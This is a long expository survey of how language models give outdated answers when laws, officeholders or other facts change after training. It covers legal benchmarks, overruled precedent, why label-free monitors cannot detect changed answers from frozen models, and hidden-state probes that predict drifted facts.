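An amended law usually governs only what happens after it takes effect, whereas new medical advice usually applies to every patient from the day it appears. The old version of the law still decides disputes about earlier events, so courts, publishers and websites have good reason to keep it and the commentary on it available. A model that applies an old rule to a contract signed today may be wrong, even if the same rule still applies to a contract signed ten years ago.

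### The date of the facts and the date of the question

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German criminal procedure. On 3 March 2017, the police stop a motorist who smells strongly of alcohol. An officer orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty. At that time the police could do this only if waiting for a judge would endanger the investigation, so the order was unlawful. A new version of the rule, in force since 24 August 2017, lets the police order blood samples themselves for certain traffic offences, including drink-driving.

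The table gives the correct answer to "Was the order lawful?" or, if the user states no date, to "Is such an order lawful?"

| Date of the traffic stop | Asked in March 2017 | Asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2017 | No | No |
| 3 March 2018 | (not yet happened) | Yes |
| None stated | No | Yes |

Elbadry and colleagues write the correct answer as a\*(φ, t). For a legal rule, t is the date of the facts, which matches the date of the question only when the user asks about the present. A model whose training text ends in early 2017 would answer "no" every time. In 2026 that answer is stale for the second and third rows but still correct for the first. A model that has learned only the current rule makes the opposite mistake and applies that rule to the 2017 stop, which came before it.

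The correct legal answer about a past event can depend on when the question is asked, because courts decide which version of a law applies and may later withdraw their rulings. India amended its law in 2018 to make it easier to force a party to carry out a contract. According to *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in late 2024. For a contract signed before the amendment, the old rule was the right answer in 2023, but by 2025 a careful answer had to say that the matter was unsettled.

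Lawmakers can also pass rules that start years later. The collection of French tax law in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) includes versions that take effect as late as 2031. LegalRuleML, a machine-readable format, therefore has separate fields for when a rule is in force, when it has effect and when it applies, as *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) notes.

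### How often cited law changes

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the law cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited section had changed or no longer existed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016. A model trained on such decisions learns from a lot of reasoning that was correct at the time but relies on legal text that has since changed.

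Individual sections change more slowly than these figures suggest, because a whole decision is counted even if only one of its citations has changed. In an earlier benchmark based mainly on Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, only 2.3% of the citations were out of date after two years. At a constant rate, half would be out of date after about 60 years. But one act can amend many sections at once, as Thailand's marriage equality act did in 2025, so two years is too short for a reliable estimate.

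Amending the text of a law doesn't always change the rule. In 759 court cases involving amended sections, Akarajaradwong and colleagues judged that the amendment changed the relevant rule in 428 and only the wording in 331. For example, the section on dividing marital property equally at divorce now refers to each spouse instead of "the man and the woman", but the shares are the same. By contrast, an edit to a cross-reference in the bankruptcy law removed a protection for some buyers.

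Benchmarks can go out of date in the same way. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a technical report on a legal language model, found outdated reference answers in LawBench, a set of Chinese legal questions built before September 2023. A model that applied the newer law could lose marks for a correct answer, so the developers added "as of September 2023" to the questions.

### Amendments after the training cutoff

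For their German test, Prior and colleagues had a language model write 697 questions from dated versions of six statutes, and legal experts accepted 312 of them. The answers to 115 questions depend on amendments made after 1 November 2024, by which time the training data of ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had ended. In one, a tenant sends an email in February 2025 to object to a termination. An email has been enough since 1 January 2025, but before then the law required a signed letter. Another 113 questions depend on an older version of a single provision, as in the blood sample case, and 84 combine several provisions.

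The table shows how often the models reached the correct outcome on the first two sets. In the last column, the system searched a collection of statutes and used only versions valid on the date of the facts.

| Model | Law that governs | From memory | With web search | With dated statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Amended after cutoff | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Amended after cutoff | 24% | 63% | 87% |
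| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version | 37% | 40% | 50% |

The figures for answers from memory probably overstate the models' knowledge of the law, because many questions have only two possible outcomes and a model can guess correctly. On the 115 questions about newer amendments, neither model gave any answer from memory with fully correct reasoning. Even when the models were given the statutes with their dates, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning.

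Prior and colleagues write that the models mostly applied superseded provisions with confidence, but they do not count these answers separately from other errors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused to answer 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did, but these counts are also hard to interpret. The instructions required each model to rely only on the legal texts provided and to say so if the information was insufficient, yet the memory test provided no texts.

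There is little evidence on current models. ChatGPT-5.1 is the newest model that this test tried on amendments too recent to be in its training data. Phan and Nguyen tested much newer models on Vietnam's provincial reform, but that reform is a single change to addresses, and the results do not show how the models handle tenancy or tax law.

Jurisdiction can also make it unclear whether an answer is stale. Pęzik and colleagues called Llama 3.1's answer about blood lead outdated, but the newer European limit does not replace the American standards that the model used. They do not mention a country in describing the question, and the answer may have been unsuitable for a worker in Europe but still correct for one in the United States. An EU limit may also not bind employers as soon as it is adopted, since member states usually have time to write EU directives into national law. The blood lead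 example comes from a single informal test, so it illustrates the risk but does not show how common it is.

Finding the new law may not be enough either. Legislatures often publish an amendment as a list of instructions, such as replacing one phrase with another, and the reader has to apply them to the old text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a test of language models on this task. The models' text matched the official version exactly in 50% of cases after one amendment and in 21% after a chain of amendments.

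### Older events under newer law

Web search can make it harder to answer questions about older events. Prior and colleagues compared questions about facts from before and after 30 October 2014. With web search, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.20 to 0.24 higher for the more recent facts. Without it, the difference was not significant. Search engines tend to return current versions of a law, which would explain the gap.

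Cymbler and colleagues tested 11 models on 209 questions about past French tax rules. The models answered 3.0% correctly from memory and 2.7% when given the current text of the right article. A system that searched dated versions of the text raised the figure to 98.3%. The two low figures are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary tax questions, because the researchers had removed every question that any of the models got right in four attempts and kept only one whose answer still appears in the current text. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that models can read a historical figure correctly once they have the version that contains it. The searches were relatively easy, though, since 84% of the questions named the article.

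The same work gives the standard French corporate tax rate as 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. It claims that a leading model asked about the 2018 rate will reliably answer 25%, but it also says that the test leaves out French corporate tax because leading models have reliably memorised such well-known figures. The example therefore illustrates a possible error and isn't evidence that current models make it.

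The Thai benchmark gives a better estimate of how much using the wrong version of a law reduces accuracy, because its questions come from court decisions and nobody removed those that models could answer. In one case, a woman with no spouse, children or living parents died, and her sister claimed her old-age payment from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the 1999 version of the law did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model given the old text produced the same answer as the court, but with the current text its answer was that the sister should receive the money.

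Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,670 cases with 13 open-weight models. Three other language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the official marking scheme of the Thai bar examination. Giving the models the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the rule, and made no difference where only the wording had changed. For repealed laws, which have no current text, the average score fell by 0.79 points.

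These losses are small compared with the French result, partly because a Thai case can depend on several provisions and the models often answered badly even with the right text. None scored above 5.8. The models still cited the right section numbers when they had the wrong version of the law. Where the rule had changed, the overlap between their citations and the court's fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so checking section numbers alone would miss most of the loss.

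The project's public ranking includes newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 when it could search the law in force on the date of each decision. But the researchers never gave these models the wrong version of the law, so the ranking does not show how much an outdated or too recent text would mislead them.

### Overruled decisions and old case law

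A court can also change the law by overruling its own earlier decision. The best-known evidence that AI tools miss such changes comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 queries to GPT-4 and to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before answering. The 2024 preprint reports that the legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

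In one error, Lexis+ AI gave an outdated answer by applying the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 decision that the US Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. Courts must now apply a much more lenient test. The published version of *Hallucination-Free* also shows that Westlaw's tool made up a statement in the federal bankruptcy rules. The study counts both errors as hallucinations because its definition covers any incorrect information, so its hallucination rates of 17% to 33% do not show how many answers relied on overruled cases. The products have also changed since the study, and *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), from the legal research site LLRX, advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions.

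A model can fail to recognise an overruling even when it has the text of the opinion. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full opinions from 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases and asked which earlier decision each opinion had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case correctly for 73% of the pairs and GPT-5 for 71%. GPT-5's accuracy on this task was 82% for overrulings since 1954 but only 35% for those before 1882. When asked directly whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" for 55 pairs. The test measures how well models read opinions rather than whether their knowledge is outdated, but a tool that misreads the newer opinion may keep treating the old case as good law.

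Old decisions may also outweigh a newer statute in the training text. In early 2026, John and colleagues tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 contract cases. On the ten cases about enforcing contracts after India's 2018 amendment, ChatGPT was right in seven, Perplexity in six and Meta AI in five. On 20 cases about long-settled contract law, they scored between 80% and 100%. A training cutoff is an unlikely cause, because the amendment was years old by then. John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments outweigh the amendment in the training text.

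Ten cases are too few to test that explanation, and some of them involve the unsettled question about older contracts. In 19 of all 60 cases (31.7%), Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. It made only five errors on the ten cases about the amendment, so at least 14 of these confident errors came from other topics. The instruction for each assistant to rule as a Supreme Court judge may also have encouraged confidence. Cymbler and colleagues propose the opposite cause for errors about French tax, that training text favours current law. Both explanations could be true if official websites display the latest statute while old judgments remain available, but neither group examined training data.

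### Unlawful advice that may never have been correct

Courts have penalised lawyers for citing outdated law as well as invented law. Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI errors has a separate category for repealed law. Its entry for *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a Colorado case from November 2025, lists four fabricated cases, four misrepresented cases and one repealed law in a lawyer's filing. The court imposed a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs.

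A model can cite a section of law that exists but apply a rule that Parliament has since replaced, so invented law and outdated law need separate tests. In the Thai benchmark, none of the 6,157 sections that Claude Fable 5.1 cited from memory was invented, while 53% of those cited by the small model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni did not exist.

New York City's business chatbot, launched in October 2023, is well known for giving unlawful advice, but most of the reported errors are not evidence of outdated knowledge. The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot said employers could take workers' tips and landlords could discriminate by source of income. The report does not show that either claim was ever correct, so these answers may be confabulations. The city closed the chatbot in early 2026, according to VICE's *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the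 City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot*.

Two other answers may have been stale. After that report, the business magazine Entrepreneur asked the chatbot for the city's minimum wage and got $15 an hour instead of $16. The chatbot also answered that shops could refuse cash, although the city has banned this since 19 November 2020. The magazine does not say whether $15 was an earlier rate or what the rule on cash was before the ban, so readers cannot tell whether the chatbot repeated an old rule or made one up.

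## Why monitors without correct answers see no change

The audits of prices, guidelines and laws found outdated answers because somebody had first looked up the current ones. A label is an answer obtained independently of the model that is correct as of a stated date. A company that runs an assistant rarely has labels for the questions its users ask, but it can log the questions, the answers and the model's confidence, and look for unusual changes. This label-free monitoring can detect a flood of spam or a faulty software update, but not a change in the facts if users keep asking the same questions.

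### The frozen-model argument

For a model that answers from its weights alone, the argument has four steps.

1. The weights are frozen, so the answer a and the confidence c depend only on the question x and on the random numbers r that the software draws when it picks words: (a, c) = f(x, r). The correct answer does not appear in this formula.
2. Suppose a fact changes, but users send the same mix of questions as before. Then x has the same distribution before and after the change, and so does r.
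3. The logged records (x, a, c) therefore also have the same distribution before and after, and so does any statistic T that a monitor computes from them.
4. A monitor raises the alarm when T passes a threshold. The operator sets the threshold so that false alarms occur at a rate of at most α. Since T has the same distribution after the change, the alarm rate is still at most α.

Collecting more records or combining several monitors does not help, because step 3 applies to every statistic. Including today's date in the model's instructions does not help either, because the inputs then vary from day to day in the same way whether or not the fact has changed.

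*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that checks, without correct answers, whether a model's inputs have changed. The researchers split the model's training data, an older reference sample and the new data into batches. They measure how far each training batch lies from a reference batch and from a new batch, then test whether the two sets of distances differ on average. If only the correct answers have changed, the test should report no change, however sensitive it is. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that without labels one can detect a change in the inputs, or in both inputs and answers, but not in the answers alone.

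### One question on two days

As an invented example, suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions a day, and 20 of them ask who the finance minister is. The minister, Adler, resigns on Tuesday night, and Brandt takes over.

| | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Questions about the finance minister | 20 | 20 |
| Answers naming Adler | 20 | 20 |
| Average confidence in those answers | 0.93 | 0.93 |
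| Correct answers about the finance minister | 20 | 0 |

The operator can fill in the first four rows from the logs. The last row requires somebody to know about Brandt.

Real counts would vary from day to day. If users asked an average of 20 questions a day about the minister, most days would bring between 11 and 29. A monitor set to raise a false alarm on 5% of days will raise about 18 a year. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in the 30 days after the resignation is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. The chance is the same in any 30 days without a resignation, so an alarm is not evidence of one.

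### An experiment on 1.37 million loans

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a version of this example on 1,370,742 loans from the US lender Lending Club. He trained a simple model on loans from 2008 to predict which borrowers would default, then applied it unchanged to each year's loans up to 2018. Four monitors compared each year with 2008. Two used the population stability index (PSI), which measures how much the distribution of a value differs between two periods. One of these covered the model's risk scores, and the other covered features of the loans such as the borrower's income. The third monitor tracked the uncertainty of the predictions, and the fourth compared the distribution of the model's confidence.

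Solozobov then altered the data in three ways. He added noise to three of the features, flipped the recorded outcome of some loans between "repaid" and "defaulted", or did both. The share of flipped outcomes rose over the years from 3% to 25% when he changed only the outcomes, and from 2% to 20% when he also added noise. The table gives the monitors' readings for 2013.

| Alteration | Outcomes flipped | Score PSI | Feature PSI | Uncertainty | Confidence shift |
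|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Outcomes only | 25% | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise only | 0% | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Noise and outcomes | 20% | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |

Flipping outcomes changed every reading by exactly zero, in this and every other year. The monitors use only the features and the model's predictions, and a frozen model computes its predictions from the features, so the flipped outcomes never enter the calculation. Any other result would have meant a programming error, which is why Solozobov calls this one a "structural verification". It illustrates the frozen-model argument but adds no evidence for it, and neither does the matching result he reports for 590,540 online payments.

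Even on the unaltered loans, the feature PSI was already 0.506 in 2009, because borrowers and lending standards had changed so much after 2008. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift. The combined alert reached its highest level, "critical", in 2011 and stayed there. In 2013 an operator would have seen a critical alert in all four rows of the table, with no way to tell whether a quarter of the outcomes had been reversed. The model was five years old by then, and Solozobov describes the set-up as a stress test, since lenders normally retrain more often.

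Nobody knows whether a borrower will default until 12 to 36 months after the loan, so a lender has to wait for its labels. A new minister's name, by contrast, is public on the first day, and the monitor misses the change only because nobody has connected it to a source that contains the name.

### Detectors tested on other data

Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) assumed this blind spot in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, although Solozobov writes that their benchmark confirmed it. They used eleven streams of real data to compare seven detectors that never use labels. They state at the outset that such detectors can't register a change in the correct answers unless the inputs change too. They also rejected most ready-made artificial streams because only the labels change in them, and built two new streams in which the inputs change as well.

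The benchmark shows that these detectors can fail even when the inputs change. Only one of the real streams had abrupt changes at known times, and it had five. D3, the detector with the best overall score on that stream, missed three of them. Another detector, BNDM, missed none but raised a false alarm about once every 4,900 records. Each figure comes from the best of many settings that Lukats and colleagues tried, and an operator without labels could not have identified that setting.

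Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested what happens when only the labels change. They took seven real datasets, shuffled each to remove any existing trend, and from a random point onwards gave every item of one class the label of another. They repeated this 50 times per dataset and ranked 14 detectors by how accurately they reported the change. Twelve of the detectors track the classifier's errors, which requires labels. The other two need no labels, because ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs and STUDD tracks how well a second model imitates the classifier.

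When the labels changed abruptly, ABCD(X) had an average rank of 13.1 out of 14 and STUDD 9.6. When the researchers instead scrambled the order of the input features, ABCD(X) came first on every dataset. The contrast fits the argument, but it is not a clean test because the classifier was not frozen and kept learning from the new labels. STUDD may have detected some of the change through the classifier's updates. Having correct answers also does not guarantee that a detector will use them well, since STUDD ranked ahead of three detectors that had the labels.

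### Traces in the questions

Step 2 of the argument assumes that the questions stay the same, but in practice they often change. Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026), in *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, object that flipping labels creates "pure but unrealistic drift", since the inputs and labels in real data probably change together. They separated the two kinds of change in five real datasets, including electricity and weather records, and tested five types of model on each kind. For most of the models, a change in the inputs was slightly more likely to lower the score than a change in the labels, so monitoring the inputs is worthwhile for such systems. But the result doesn't apply to a question about a minister, where the change of label makes every previously right answer wrong, while a change in the number of questions doesn't affect whether the answers are right.

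A resignation would probably bring a surge of questions, and a simple count would immediately show a rise from, say, 20 a day to 60. But the count would also rise after a budget or a scandal, and it does not contain the new minister's name. The wording of the questions can be more useful. A user who asks what Brandt plans to do about taxes has supplied outside information, which a monitor could detect by looking for new names next to old job titles.

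When interest falls back to 20 questions a day, however, the mix of questions matches the old one again and the alarm stops, but the model still answers "Adler". Many changes may not cause a noticeable surge. For example, a new supplementary premium for German health insurance or a lower treatment threshold for hepatitis B matters to people who would have asked the same questions anyway, in the same words.

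Some monitors are designed to ignore changes in the questions that don't affect the model. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, count how many inputs fall in the region where a classifier is unsure. They report far fewer false alarms than with monitors of the inputs alone, and results comparable to those of a detector with full labels. They also write that the count can "vicariously" track changes in the correct answers, but it can do so only when such a change comes with new inputs near the classifier's boundary. The count depends only on the inputs and a fixed classifier, so it stays the same if the inputs do. A model may be less sure of answers that are likely to change, but that uncertainty would be there before the change as well as after it, so it wouldn't show that the change had happened.

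### Corrections from users

A user who replies "No, it's Brandt now" gives the operator the new answer. Corrections can reveal a change that caused no surge, and they continue for as long as the model is wrong. But people who already know who the minister is have little reason to ask, so most of those who do ask can't correct the answer.

User corrections are also less useful for rarely asked questions. If one user in 20 corrects a wrong answer, the question about the minister yields about one correction a day, but a question asked once a week yields about one every 20 weeks, which is easy to overlook among other complaints. Some corrections will be wrong, because users remember old facts too. An operator therefore has to check each correction against a source before acting on it, which produces a label.

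A rise in negative ratings or complaints shows that users are unhappy, but not which fact has changed. Solozobov notes that operational counts of this kind, such as the number of cases sent for manual review, miss gradual changes that stay within the normal range.

### Disagreement with another model

An operator could ask a second model the same questions and track how often the answers differ, since two models that disagree can't both be right. Solozobov considers this the most promising signal for some changes that leave the inputs untouched, but he did not test it because the loan data come with only one model. He points out that it fails if all the models go out of date in the same way.

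If both models are frozen, their rate of disagreement also depends only on the questions, so Brandt's appointment leaves it unchanged. The second model helps only if its training text is recent enough to include the appointment. Disagreement then jumps on the day the operator installs the newer model, which may be months after the resignation. Sethi and Kantardzic describe an early method that works on the same principle. It pairs a classifier trained on all past data with one trained only on the latest data, and treats a growing difference between them as a sign of change. The outside information comes from the recent labels used to train the second classifier.

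A newer model will still miss anything that happened after its own cutoff. It may also have learned a new fact but not use it, like the models that had learned of Vietnam's provincial reform but still named the old provinces. Many disagreements between the newer and older models have nothing to do with changed facts, because either model may have made up its answer. The operator then has to find out which answer is right.

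### Search results and checked answers

An assistant that searches the web gets outside information from the pages it retrieves, so the frozen-model argument no longer applies to it. But a monitor can still mislead its operator. When the assistant's answers switch from Adler to Brandt, the monitor may raise an alarm on the day the assistant starts answering correctly. The monitor detects no change if the assistant finds a page about Brandt and still answers Adler, as ChatGPT did when it named Pope Francis. Comparing the answers with the retrieved pages would reveal the conflict, but it wouldn't show which of the two is current.

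In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) test for concept shift by comparing patients' data together with the true labels before and after a given date. They discuss software that predicts diagnoses and risks, not language models, and name new medical guidelines as one cause of concept shift. Few developers are ready to run such a test. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

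Labels reveal a change only if they cover a question whose answer has changed. If an auditor checks 50 of Wednesday's 1,000 answers at random, there is a 35% chance that none of them is about the finance minister. Checking all 1,000 would show accuracy falling by just two percentage points, which could be mistaken for normal variation. An operator can avoid this by choosing a list of questions in advance and re-checking their answers on a schedule, provided the list includes a question about the minister.

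## An experiment on officeholders and model uncertainty

A frozen model's confidence in an answer does not change when the answer becomes outdated, but it may have been lower from the start than the model's confidence in answers that stayed correct. If so, an operator could check just the uncertain answers. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry and colleagues tested this on public offices, coaching jobs and company ownership. They concluded that a model's uncertainty is almost no help in identifying which facts have changed, but that another signal inside the model helps a lot.

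### Uncertainty about words and about meanings

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability p to every possible token. Token entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ p ln p.

If one token has all the probability, H is 0. If k tokens are equally likely, H is ln k, which is 0.69 for two tokens and 2.30 for ten.

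Token entropy mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model may be equally likely to begin with "Tom Wolf" or "The governor is Tom Wolf" and still give the same name every time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, remove the doubt about wording in three steps. They sample several answers to the same question, normally ten. Another language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, they add up the probabilities of the answers in each group C and compute the entropy over groups:

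SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C).

If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace P(C).

Suppose a model with a cutoff in September 2022 answers each of these questions ten times. The counts are invented.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris 10 times | 0 |
| Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf 10 times, in various wordings | 0 |
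| Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Four wrong names, 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.28 |

An operator who flags answers with high semantic entropy will catch the invented coaches but miss the former governor. Semantic entropy measures only how much the answers vary, so the former governor's name gets the same score as "Paris."

Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it varies with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. Their method, semantic entropy, does not cover consistent errors that a model learned from its training data, such as common misconceptions. Wolf's name is the same kind of error, although the training text was correct when people wrote it. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted errors of all kinds with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for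 entropy without grouping.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples. In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. For errors that varied between samples, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92. The low scores are largely a result of selecting errors that never vary, since such errors have almost no semantic entropy.

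Their count of repeated errors is more informative. In models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer as model size increased, but repeated errors did not. The questions covered science and trivia, and the count does not separate outdated answers from other repeated errors.

### Offices, coaches and owners from 2010 to 2026

Elbadry and colleagues took 1,342 facts from Wikidata about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. They turned these into 3,511 questions, each about a specific year between 2010 and 2026, and took the correct answers from a copy of Wikidata dated 27 April 2026. They tested six open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

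In the experiment, a question counts as drifted for a model if the correct holder took over after the model's cutoff. A stale answer to such a question can name the person who held the post at the cutoff, like Wolf, or someone who had already left by then, like Thomas Tuchel at Paris Saint-Germain. Elbadry and colleagues count the two kinds separately and use "stale recall" only for the second. The table gives the number of wrong answers to drifted questions.

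| Model | Cutoff | Holder at the cutoff (like Wolf) | Earlier holder (like Tuchel) | Nobody in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 165 | 190 | 864 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 46 | 58 | 395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 81 | 76 | 332 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 19 | 18 | 226 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 56 | 71 | 135 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 29 | 41 | 187 |

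About 72% of these wrong answers named nobody in the record, so they were confabulations. The models had probably never learned many of the facts, since only 7% to 22% of each model's answers were correct answers about posts that had not drifted. A drifted question is therefore one whose correct answer has changed, whether or not the model ever knew the old answer.

### A probe trained on changed facts

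As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Elbadry and colleagues took the hidden state h at the first word of the answer and fitted a linear probe, a formula that turns it into a score:

s = w · h + b.

The weights w and the constant b come from training on questions labelled as drifted or not drifted. A positive score predicts drift. All questions about one fact went into either the training set or the test set, so the probe could not rely on memorising which posts had changed holders. They tried every layer and reported the best, but the top five layers differed by at most 0.007 in AUROC, so choosing among them had little effect.

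A probe could score well by using only the year in the question, because a question about 2015 cannot have drifted for a model with a 2022 cutoff, while many questions about 2025 have. With all years included, AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98. When Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested the probes only on years after each model's cutoff, AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.95. The best layer also changed in five of the six models, which suggests that the earlier probes had relied partly on the year.

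They compared the probe with methods that measure uncertainty or look for signs of truth. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models for the later years only.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Probabilities of the first word | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.54 |
| SEP | Hidden state, trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.57 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden state, trained to separate true from false statements | 0.53 |
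| CCS | Hidden state, searched for a truth signal without labels | 0.54 |
| Small neural network | Hidden state, trained on drift labels | 0.82 |
| Linear probe | Hidden state, trained on drift labels | 0.89 |

Including several other measures of output probability, all the methods without drift labels scored between 0.49 and 0.57, close to chance.

The year can help a probe even when every question is about a year after the cutoff. Suppose posts have a half-life of four years and the test has equal numbers of questions about one, two and three years after the cutoff. Then 16%, 29% and 41% of the questions, respectively, have drifted, and ranking them by year alone gives an AUROC of 0.63. A rule that also used the type of post would probably do better, since coaches tend to leave sooner than owners sell. None of the listed baselines uses only the year and the type of post, so it is unclear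 how much of the 0.89 such a rule could explain.

### Uncertainty in correct, stale and invented answers

AUROC here measures how well a method separates drifted questions from the rest. The models also got many undrifted questions wrong, so a method that ranked every wrong answer above every correct one could still score badly. The baselines' scores therefore do not show how well uncertainty separates outdated answers from correct ones, which is what an operator would need to know.

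On that comparison, uncertainty carries some information. The average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about undrifted posts, 1.99 for answers like Tuchel and 2.93 for confabulations. If entropy was measured with natural logarithms, these values correspond to an even choice among about 3, 7 and 19 words. Some of this uncertainty may be about how to word the answer. Still, Elbadry and colleagues go too far when they write that methods based on uncertainty are "blind to drift by construction".

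Uncertainty is a weak filter for stale answers, though. With a threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy, 55% of stale answers passed. 31% had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if stale and correct answers had the same entropy distribution. The threshold flagged the other 45% of stale answers. It flags only 20% of the group used to set the percentile, so whichever group that was, it flagged stale answers more than twice as often. The share of stale answers that passed ranged from 37% for Llama 3.1 to 72% for Qwen 2.5, but Qwen gave only 18 stale answers.

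These figures leave out answers like Wolf, who was still in office at the cutoff. Such answers are the most typical kind of stale answer and may be harder to catch. The training text supported Wolf as governor up to the cutoff but already contained Tuchel's successors, so a model's uncertainty would probably be lower for Wolf than for Tuchel.

### Directions in the hidden state

The claim of blindness rests on the directions of the probes' weights. Elbadry and colleagues trained two more probes, one for whether the answer was correct and one for uncertainty, and compared the directions of all three. The cosine between two directions is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line. Between the drift direction and either of the other two, the cosine never exceeded 0.136 in absolute value. When they removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden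 states and retrained the drift probe, its AUROC changed by at most 0.001.

This is good evidence that the drift probe uses information the other probes do not, but weaker evidence that uncertainty contains no information about drift. A hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are typically almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value.

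Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge that probes at right angles can still give correlated scores. The correlation between drift and uncertainty scores was small, at most 0.20. When they computed the directions without training a probe, by subtracting one group's average hidden state from another's, the cosine between drift and uncertainty reached 0.60. They attribute the overlap to other features that affect both, such as unfamiliar names. But an operator who only wants to decide which answers to check could still use such a feature.

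### The same question put to models with different cutoffs

To show that the probe detects what a particular model has learned, Elbadry and colleagues asked pairs of models identical questions about posts that had changed hands between the two models' cutoffs. Each answer had therefore changed since the older model's cutoff but not since the newer one's. They scored each model with its own probe. In 12 pairs, the probability that the older model scored higher was between 0.975 and 0.998. It was 0.992 even for Mistral and Llama 3.1, whose cutoffs are only three months apart.

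The fame of a club or the type of post cannot by itself explain this result, because both models received the same question. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. The start of 2025 is more than two years after Llama 2's cutoff but less than one year after Qwen's. A probe that responded only to the time between the cutoff and the year in the question would also score Llama 2 higher.

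A control group of posts that did not change hands between the two cutoffs could settle this. If the older model's probe also scored those questions higher, the probe would be responding to dates rather than to changes in the facts. The reported comparison includes only posts that changed hands.

Some of the questions had probably also been used to train the probes. Elbadry and colleagues held back a fifth of the facts for testing, or about 700 questions, but their comparison of Llama 2 and Qwen uses 985. Unless they trained new probes for this experiment, several hundred of those questions came from the training set.

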